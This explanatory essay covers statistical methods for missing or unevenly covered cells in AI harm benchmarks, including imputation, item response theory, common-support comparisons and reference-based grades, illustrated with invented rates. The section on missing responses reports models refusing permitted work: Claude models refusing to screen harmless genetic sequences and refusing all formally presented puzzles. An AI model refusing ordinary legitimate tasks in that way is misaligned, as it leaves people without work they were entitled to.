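Extra information about an empty cell may improve the prediction less than its overall correlation with the outcome suggests. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages and compared their scores on a general knowledge test with the share of attacks that succeeded against them. Across the 100 combinations, better test scores went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). After removing each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The test scores therefore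 help predict which models and languages are weaker overall, but barely help predict which model is unusually weak in which language. An analyst can often estimate the averages from the filled cells already, but still lacks the interaction between model and language.

Low-rank matrix completion takes a different approach to interactions. It starts from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each test, and looks for a few hidden factors that explain most of the variation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to log odds and then predicts each missing score as:

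overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + interaction from two factors

The first three terms are the additive prediction on the log-odds scale. The last term accounts for some models doing better on certain kinds of benchmark, such as coding, than their overall level suggests. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores at random, the median prediction error was 4.6 points.

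BenchPress's prediction error is small enough to help decide whether to run an expensive capability test, where scores range widely, but it would be too large for the missing self-harm cell, where the two predictions are only 3.2 points apart. BenchPress might do better on low violation rates, since it predicts benchmarks more accurately when their scores vary less, but someone would have to test that.

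A more basic obstacle is that BenchPress needs some scores in every column. Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped benchmarks with scores for fewer than eight models. The v0.5 cell for malicious users and self-harm is empty for all 13 models, so its column would have no scores from which to estimate an offset. The method suits comparisons between models where one model lacks a score that others have, but not a cell for which nobody wrote test items.

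Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, works with single prompts. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model m responds safely to prompt j is:

P(safe) = σ(aⱼ × (θₘ − bⱼ))

Here σ converts log odds to a probability, θ is the model's safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. After estimating a and b from many models' responses, an analyst can estimate a new model's θ from its responses to some of the prompts and predict its responses to the rest.

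She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, used this method on a data-analysis agent at Meta. A full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. They fitted the parameters to 287 earlier runs and tested the method on 287 later ones, replacing each verdict they had not observed with its predicted probability. For violations, the same formula is:

estimated rate = (observed violations + sum of predicted probabilities for the other prompts) / all prompts

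For example, if 60 of a cell's 100 prompts produce 3 violations and the other 40 have an average predicted violation probability of 4%, the estimate is (3 + 1.6) / 100 = 4.6%. With 200 of the 519 questions, chosen one at a time to be as informative as possible, She and Lin's estimate of the full pass rate was off by 1.03 points on average. A plain average over 200 random questions was off by 1.79 points.

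### Missing prompts and missing cells

She and Lin's result is good evidence that an analyst can skip prompts whose difficulty is already known, but it doesn't extend to an empty cell, where the prompts have not been written and there are no past responses from which to estimate their difficulty. An analyst could assume that the missing prompts would be about as hard as those in related cells, but that is a less obvious form of the same no-interaction assumption.

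Accuracy on held-out prompts can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose an analyst hides a random 10% of the 26,530 hate prompts from malicious users and predicts their violation rate from the other 90%. If the true rate is 4% and the prompts are independent, the error will typically be about 0.4 percentage points. It would be this small whether hazard and persona interact strongly or not at all, because the analyst never predicts the rate for a combination that has no data.

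The pattern of missing results matters even when every cell has some results. The usual guarantees for matrix completion assume that gaps are random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented in their table, which violates this assumption. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) includes tests in which responses are not missing at random. For example, they may be more likely to be missing for certain models and prompts, or missing because a prompt triggers a safety mechanism. The paper's method still recovered the models' scores accurately. These tests are more realistic than random deletion, but predicting scattered missing responses is still easier than predicting results for a combination that no model has faced.

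### Testing predictions on hidden cells

An analyst can find out how well a method predicts empty cells by pretending that filled ones are empty.

1. Choose filled cells that resemble the gap and contain enough prompts to give a reliable rate.
2. Hide every response in one of them, for all models if the real gap affects all models.
3. Refit the whole model without those responses, including any choice of scale or spread.
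4. Predict the hidden rate and its range, then compare them with the observed rate.
5. Repeat for each chosen cell and report every error, the largest error and how often the range contained the observed rate.
6. Compare the errors with those of a simple rule, such as the average of the same persona's other cells.

In v0.5, the six filled cells for malicious users are the obvious ones to hide. An additive model could also predict the typical-user cells for the same six hazards, but not the two filled cells for self-harm, because hiding either one disconnects self-harm or vulnerable users from the rest of the table.

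Here is the procedure for one model, using new invented rates that vary between hazards. Each prediction is the hazard's own typical-user rate plus the average gap for the other five hazards.

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user (hidden) | Predicted in points | Predicted in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.4% | 2% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Hate | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
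| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.2% | 1% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Non-violent crimes | 1% | 6% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Sex-related crimes | 2% | 12% | 4.7% | 11.0% |
| Violent crimes | 0.5% | 3% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Average error | | | 2.9 points | 0.5 points |

For this model, log odds are clearly the better scale. Adding percentage points is hardly more accurate than ignoring the hazard and averaging the other five malicious-user rates, which gives an average error of 3.5 points. The additive method looks good on hate, so hiding a single cell isn't enough to compare the methods.

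The largest log-odds error is 1.2 points, for hate. An error of that size in the self-harm cell would change an equal-weight category score by 0.4 points. But that maximum comes from only six cells, so even if self-harm were just like the other hazards, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that its error would be larger. Self-harm may also be different, since a model could mistake a request to harm someone else in this way for a request from a person at risk.

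The usual measures of fit cannot replace this test. Luettgau and colleagues recommend choosing between regressions using scores that estimate how well each would predict new data. *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar score for MRP, a survey method that predicts every combination of levels with a hierarchical regression and then post-stratifies the predictions.

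Kuh and colleagues simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people and compared regressions that used different predictors. A score that measures accuracy on one left-out person at a time identified the best and worst regressions for estimating the population average but misordered the others. For estimates of small groups, the best regression varied from group to group. They suggest that errors for individuals cancel out when averaged, so a regression that predicts individuals slightly better need not give better averages. A benchmark analyst should likewise judge a method by its errors on cells and on the category score.

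No one appears to have published a test that hides whole hazard-persona cells in a harm benchmark and predicts their values. Two recent studies apply item response theory to safety data, but both test it on new models rather than on hidden cells.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a separate model to each of six safety benchmarks and held out 10 AI models at a time. On one benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, they could skip up to 99.9% of the prompts and still rank the held-out models much as the full test did, with a correlation above 0.90. That leaves about six of 5,694 prompts to cover 314 risk categories, so at least 308 categories would have no prompts. An overall ranking can therefore be accurate even when we know almost nothing about most cells.

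Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, and tested their shortened benchmarks on held-out models. A single safety factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' results, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to how strictly models refuse harmful requests. A model's good results in the filled cells are therefore weak evidence that it would do well in an empty cell that depends on a different factor.

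A large crossed benchmark such as SORRY-Bench would suit the missing test, because it has prompts for all 924 combinations of category and rewording. With only 10 prompts per cell, the observed rates are too noisy to check predictions one at a time, but an analyst could hide many cells and estimate the average error after allowing for that noise. The test couldn't cover combinations that SORRY-Bench lacks, such as Tamil slang.

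### Declining to predict

Without such a test, leaving a rate blank is a reasonable choice. Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) did this in *PresenceBench*, which tests whether four AI models give better answers when they receive a description of the user's state, such as how focused the user is. Human raters checked 360 cases for serious safety failures and found 13 (3.6%, 95% interval 1.9% to 6.1%). Many other responses had ratings for quality but not for safety, and Arroyo Gallego and colleagues "do not impute safety status for unrated UX [user experience] cells".

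Filling those gaps with the average failure rate of 3.6% would have made the models and conditions look more alike than the evidence supports. The observed rate ranged from 0 of 90 cases for GPT-5.6 Terra to 8 of 90 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was 1 of 72 when models received no description of the user and 6 of 72 when they received one with instructions on how to respond. These differences are uncertain. Counting the filled values as observations would also have made the interval too narrow.

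Because of this decision, Arroyo Gallego and colleagues couldn't withhold credit from a preferred response that was unsafe. Their main results come from raters choosing the better of two responses, and both responses had safety ratings in only 12 of about 600 pairs. They therefore report safety separately from preference.

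## When comparisons between models stay valid

Many readers consult a benchmark mainly to find out which of several models is safest. If two models answer the same prompts, an uneven spread of prompts over cells does not bias the difference between their scores, because every cell has the same weight for both:

score of A − score of B = Σ꜀ w(c) × [r(A, c) − r(B, c)]

Here w(c) is the cell's share of the prompts, and r(A, c) and r(B, c) are the two models' violation rates in it. The difference is correct for the released mix of prompts, but the models may rank differently on another mix. If the models have results for different cells, their weights differ, and their raw scores aren't comparable even for the released mix.

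### A reversal within one hazard

The next table uses invented violation rates for two models on the v0.5 hate prompts.

| Hate prompts | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 0.2% | 1.5% | A |
| Malicious user | 4.0% | 3.5% | B |
| Raw score (2.6% typical users) | 3.9% | 3.4% | B |
| Equal-weight mean | 2.1% | 2.5% | A |

Model A is 1.3 points better for typical users and 0.5 points worse for malicious ones. If typical users have weight w, the models tie when 1.3 × w = 0.5 × (1 − w), which gives w = 0.5 / 1.8, or about 28%. Model B is safer below that share and model A above it. A company that expects 90% of its hate-related requests to come from typical users should prefer A, even though B has the better raw score, because A would have a violation rate of 0.6% against 1.7% for B.

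A model that is better in every cell ranks higher under any weights, as long as both models get the same weights. This pattern is hard to recognize when cells contain few prompts. Suppose one model has a true violation rate of 4% in every SORRY-Bench category and another has 8%. With 10 original prompts per category and independent responses, the better model will still show more violations by chance in about 17% of the 44 categories, or about seven. An analyst who finds a reversal in a thin cell should check it with more prompts before reporting that the ranking depends on how the categories are weighted.

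### Models with different filled cells

A model can be safer in every cell and still have a worse raw score if the cells are weighted differently for the two models, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose model C has violation rates of 1% for typical users and 4% for malicious ones, while model D has 2% and 5%. Testers run C on 100 typical-user prompts and 900 malicious-user prompts, and D on 900 and 100. The raw score is 3.7% for C and 2.3% for D, although C is safer for both kinds of user.

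The usual remedy is to compare the models only on their common support, the set of cells in which every compared model has scored responses, and to give those cells the same weights for every model. The comparison then doesn't cover the excluded cells. Adding models also tends to shrink the common support, as in this invented example with three models and three languages.

| Model | English | French | Hindi | Mean of available rates |
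|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2% | 6% | not run | 4% |
| F | not run | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| G | 4% | not run | 6% | 5% |

No language has results for all three models, so their common support is empty. Each pair shares one language, but the pairwise results give no consistent ranking, because E beats G in English, G beats F in Hindi, and F beats E in French. E has the lowest average rate, but it is also the only model without results in Hindi, where rates are highest. An additive model of language and model effects adjusts for this and shows no difference between the three.

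### A procedure for claims that one model is better

Huang combines these checks into a procedure for deciding whether a published ranking supports the claim that one system beats another.

1. State the target mix of tasks, the source of the labels and the smallest difference that matters.
2. Find the common support. If the target gives weight to a cell that either system lacks, the full comparison is unsupported, and the analyst must narrow the target or model the missing results.
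3. Standardize both scores by recalculating them with the target weights.
4. Calculate an interval for the difference, resampling matched tasks where the data allow it.
5. Apply a practical margin. A system wins only if the interval excludes zero and the estimated difference is at least as large as the margin.
6. Calculate how far the weights would have to move within the common support to reverse the order.

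Each comparison is classified by the first of four problems that applies to it. The first is that the comparison is unsupported, and the second is that expert and automatic labels give different winners. Third, a comparison is "underpowered" if the interval includes zero or the difference is below the margin. Fourth, it is "target-sensitive" if switching to the target weights reverses the winner or clearly changes the gap by more than the margin. A comparison with none of these problems is "stable".

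In the hate example, reversing the order requires moving 25 percentage points of weight from malicious to typical users. Huang reports this distance as 0.50 because the measure counts the moved weight twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The distance is infinite if one system is better in every shared cell.

The interval should use the pairing of responses. Suppose models A and B both violate on the same 3% of the 26,530 malicious-user prompts, A alone violates on another 1%, and B alone on another 0.5%. With a and b for the shares on which only one model fails, the variance of the difference is:

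variance = [a + b − (a − b)²] / n

This gives a standard error of 0.075 percentage points for the 0.5-point difference. Treating the two sets of responses as independent would give 0.165.

Both figures assume independent prompts. If the paired differences have a correlation of 0.1 within the 65 fragments behind these prompts, the standard error rises to about 0.48 points and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.45 to 1.45 points. So v0.5 may not have enough distinct hate prompts to show that B is safer even for malicious users.

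Huang uses a default margin of 2 percentage points, which is reasonable for agents that succeed on 20% to 80% of tasks but too wide for most harm benchmarks. The published v0.5 reference rates range from 0.3% to 3.0%, so few comparisons between good models could pass. Huang allows a benchmark-specific margin instead, and a limit on the ratio of two violation rates would probably suit harm scores better.

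Simulations give some support for the labels. Huang drew 300 datasets for each of five known situations, with two systems and four cells, and the procedure gave the right label in 95.7% to 100% of datasets, depending on the situation. A simpler rule that ignored uncertainty about the effect of reweighting did much worse, mislabeling a stable winner as target-sensitive in 47 of 300 datasets.

In another simulation, four agents received an uneven mix of tasks, and the target score weighted four task groups equally. Standardizing reduced the average error from 1.84 to 1.28 percentage points. With uncorrected labels from an automatic judge, the error was 4.01 points even after standardizing, so the judge mattered more than the weights in this setting. None of these tests had more than a few cells, so they don't show how well the procedure would work with hundreds of cells that each contain little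 data.

### Results on agent leaderboards

Huang then applied the procedure to public leaderboards for AI agents. These benchmarks measure how often an agent completes a task rather than how often it causes harm, so the results show how fragile a ranking can be but not how often harm rankings fail.

| Benchmark | Pairs compared | Stable | Target-sensitive | Underpowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 45, among the top 10 submissions | 5 | 1 | 39 |
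| AgentRewardBench | 6, among four agents | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| tau2-bench | 6, among four systems | 0 | 0 | 6 |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks from 12 code repositories. Weighting the repositories equally changed one of the 134 submissions' scores by 12 points. It also reversed the order of two top submissions. One that had tied for first place fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, while the other fell only from 78.8% to 78.0%. But their intervals (69.0% to 83.3% and 69.4% to 84.6%) are almost the same, so neither order is well supported. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons at once, none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

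AgentRewardBench, which covers web tasks, has an empty cell because Llama 3.3 has no runs on VisualWebArena, one of the benchmark's four task groups. A comparison of all four agents therefore has to leave that group out. With equal weights on the other three groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate falls from 33.9% to 30.0% and GPT-4o's from 32.8% to 27.6%, but the order of the agents stays the same. Claude also stayed first in all 1,000 trials in which Huang randomly varied the weights around equality. But replacing human experts' labels with those of a GPT-4o-mini judge moved GPT-4o ahead of Claude into first place. Most harm benchmarks rely on automatic judges, so their rankings may also depend on the judge.

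On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, 34 of 44 submissions covered retail but only 18 covered banking. The main comparison used four systems with results for airlines, retail and telecoms. Weighting those domains equally moved scores by at most 2.2 points and left all six pairwise comparisons unresolved. Settings mattered much more than weights, as o4-mini succeeded on between 42.1% and 98.9% of telecoms tasks depending on the run mode. Two systems' results in the same cell may therefore not be comparable if their run modes differ.

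### Ranking models with missing scores

Uneven coverage is an old problem in AI testing. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark suite, showed which of its scenarios earlier researchers had tested each model on. It also listed 405 datasets from 33 earlier evaluations, and 21 of HELM's scenarios appeared in none of those evaluations. Coverage was still thin in May 2026, when Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks. Only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score before they removed the models and benchmarks with the sparsest coverage.

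One response is to combine rankings instead of scores. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, rank the systems that have a score on each task, then consider every complete ranking that agrees with this partial one. In the language example, F beats E in French and G has no score, so G could be first, second or third. F beats G in two of these three rankings and therefore gets two thirds of a win over G. The systems are then ordered by their total wins over all tasks, a voting method known as the Borda count. For models E, F and G, this gives a three-way tie, which is fairer than the average that put E first.

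Himmi and colleagues tested the method by randomly deleting known scores from four collections of language tasks and checking how closely the new ranking matched the one from the full data. With roughly 5% to 40% of scores missing, the rank correlation was more than 10 points higher than when models were ranked by the average of their available scores. This shows that the method's rankings are more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. The two methods' rankings also differed considerably, with average rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.36.

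The method has two weaknesses for harm benchmarks. First, it treats every rank as equally likely for a missing model, which places that model in the middle of the ranking. If one of 10 models skips Hindi, it gets credit for beating 4.5 of the other nine there, so a developer gains by skipping Hindi if its model would have come last. Second, rankings ignore the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.1 points in one hazard cancels a deficit of 30 points in another. For a safety decision, it seems better to publish the incomplete table and compare pairs of models on the cells they share.

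### Responses missing for one model only

A model can lose responses even in cells where it has some results. Provider filters block prompts, requests fail, and some models don't support every language. A check for common support, as Huang defines it, will miss most of these losses because it counts a cell as covered once each model has a single result in it.

The losses can be large and can vary by model and prompt style. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test of puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, which scored at least 0.91 on the 14 that got through. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles when they were presented formally but accepted some in prose. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, did not have this problem. If a benchmark counts blocks as failures, a filter like this makes a capable model look incapable. On a harm benchmark that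 counts blocks as safe, the same filter would keep a model's violation rate below 2.4% even if every response that got through was a violation.

Results are often more likely to be missing for dangerous prompts than for harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to screen genetic sequences, 100 standing in for toxins and 100 for harmless material. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 57 of the toxin group and 37 of the harmless group, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. Error rates on the remaining sequences therefore come from an unrepresentative sample.

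This can make a model look safer than it is on a harm benchmark. In an invented example, a cell has 20 very dangerous prompts, on which a model has a 30% violation rate, and 80 milder ones, on which it has a 2% rate. Two companies offer the same model, but one adds a filter that blocks 15 of the 20 dangerous prompts.

| Treatment of the 15 blocked prompts | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
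| Drop them for the filtered model only | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| Drop them for both | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Count each block as safe | 3.1% | 7.6% |
| Bound the model's rate without its filter | 3.1% to 18.1% | 7.6% |

Dropping the prompts for only one model is the worst choice. It makes the filtered model look less than half as likely to violate, while the label "violation rate on answered prompts" implies that the filter doesn't affect the result.

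Dropping the filtered prompts for both models correctly shows that the underlying models are the same, but it also removes most of the dangerous prompts from the test. A third model with an 80% violation rate on dangerous prompts would score 17.6% on the full cell and only 6.6% on the remaining 85 prompts, so one company's filter would make a competitor's model look much safer.

Counting a block as safe is right if the question is about the product that people use. Zhao and Lin do this in DeputyBench because a company deploying the agent would see the same behaviour. Filters ended only 10 of their 13,500 runs, all on suspicious requests and eight on the same request. Removing those runs changed no model's safety rate by more than about 0.1 percentage points and didn't change the ranking. Under their rules, a block on a legitimate request would count as a task not done, so a provider couldn't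 get a perfect record by blocking everything, as it could on a benchmark without harmless prompts.

A bound is often informative enough about the model's own behaviour. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tested five models on 480 prompts that seek dangerous biomedical details. The provider's safeguards blocked 93 prompts for GPT-5.6-Sol and none for the other four. GPT-5.6-Sol gave detailed information in 103 responses, which is 21.5% of all prompts and 26.6% of those it answered. The 26.6% rate isn't directly comparable with the other models' rates, which cover all 480 prompts.

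If GPT-5.6-Sol had disclosed details on every blocked prompt, its disclosure rate would have been 40.8%, still below DeepSeek V4 Pro (49.2%) and Qwen 3.7 Max (64.0%). If it had disclosed details on none of them, its rate would still have been above Claude Sonnet 5's (9.2%). Only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro (36.7%) depends on the blocked prompts. To exceed Gemini's rate, GPT-5.6-Sol would have had to disclose details on more than 73 of the 93 blocked prompts, or over 78%. That is about three times its rate on the prompts it answered, so the published order of the models would probably hold without the filter, apart from sampling error.

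A benchmark may need two denominators. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) calculates refusal rates over all attempts, including provider blocks, but pass rates only over runs with a valid decision. This is sensible as long as readers see both rates, since the pass rate alone does not show how many runs it excludes.

Errors differ from blocks because a user whose request times out will usually try again, so a failed request is not a safe response. The first step is to repeat the request with the same settings. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments, did this for empty and failed responses. If responses are still missing, the analyst can bound their effect.

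Lumen-bench had 32 malformed responses among 194,400, 17 from Llama 3.1 8B and 15 from Llama 3.3 70B. Bonás and colleagues excluded these responses instead of counting them as refusals. When comparing languages, they also dropped the matching response in the other language. Llama 3.1 8B took harmful actions in 23.75% of its usable trials. Its rate over all 6,480 trials must lie between 23.7% and 24.0%, so the excluded responses can't affect its place in the ranking.

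Bonás and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the two Llama models, which changed one conclusion. With all 30 models and a neutral system prompt, harmful actions were significantly more common in Hindi than in English (adjusted p = 0.035), but with the other 28 the difference was not significant (p = 0.091). Dropping two models because of 32 responses discards far more information than the errors did.

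Dropping models makes more sense when many of their responses are missing. *GlobeBench* had 3,696 provider refusals, all from four Claude models. It counted these as failures in the main scores, then repeated some comparisons without the four models, and its conclusions did not change. A check like this can confirm a general finding, but it can't show how the excluded models compare with the rest.

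When a model doesn't support a language, a whole cell is usually empty, and the fairest ranking excludes that language for every model or reports it separately. Running the prompts anyway can give misleading results. In a pilot with images and prompts in several languages, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. Harmless tasks can expose this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both took no harmful actions in Lumen-bench, but Claude completed 61 of 110 harmless tasks and Gemini completed all 110. Gemini's result is therefore better evidence than Claude's that a model can use the tools and does not misuse them.

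Predicting missing results from other models' responses is risky when a filter caused the gaps, because the gaps aren't random. For example, the method in *CollabEval* (2026) assumes that evaluators chose the answered prompts independently, but a safety filter selects them based on content.

### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate avoids some of these problems by comparing each system with a reference on the same prompts. For every grade except Excellent, Ghosh and colleagues divide the system's violation rate by the reference rate. A ratio of at most 0.5 is graded Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 Good, from 1.5 up to 3 Fair, and anything higher Poor.

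Dividing every system's score by the same reference rate can't change their order. But, as with the v0.5 grades, the ratio depends on the mix unless the ratio is the same in every cell. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the reference system has violation rates of 0.5% for naive users and 2% for knowledgeable ones, and the tested system has rates of 1.2% and 2.2%.

| Share of naive users | Reference | Tested system | Ratio | Grade |
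|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.70% | 2.00% | 1.18 | Good |
| 50% (about the AILuminate mix) | 1.25% | 1.70% | 1.36 | Good |
| 80% | 0.80% | 1.40% | 1.75 | Fair |

The grade drops to Fair once naive users make up 64% of the mix, even though the system's own violation rate is lower with that mix. Both systems have lower violation rates with naive users, but the reference system's rate falls more.

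The reference also depends on the mix. Ghosh and colleagues take the two best-scoring systems that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, then use the higher of their two violation rates, both overall and for each hazard. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better. A different mix might change which two systems score best, or which of the two has the higher violation rate. The reference will also become stricter as small open models improve, so Good grades from different years may not be equivalent.

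Missing responses can affect the ratio too. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they accessed some systems through interfaces where developers can add safeguards. Suppose the reference is the unfiltered model from the earlier example. The same model with the filter has a ratio of 3.1 / 7.6 = 0.41 if blocks count as safe and 0.48 if the scorer drops them for the filtered version only. Either way, the filtered version would earn Very Good, while an unfiltered copy would earn Good. The better grade is accurate for the product if blocks count as safe, but it is not evidence that the underlying model is safer.

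Chance matters most for single hazards because they have fewer prompts. If a system and the reference both have a true violation rate of 1%, each will have about 120 violations on 12,000 prompts, and an approximate 95% range for the ratio of their rates is 0.78 to 1.29, well inside the Good band. On the 1,000 prompts for one hazard, each will have about 10 violations, and the range is 0.42 to 2.4, which covers Very Good, Good and Fair. These ranges assume that the two systems' responses are independent. They would be narrower if both systems tended to fail on the same prompts, but small differences between hazard grades are still unreliable.

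Ghosh and colleagues list grading each persona separately as one possible improvement to AILuminate. The system in the last table would then get Fair for naive users and Good for knowledgeable ones, regardless of the mix of the two.
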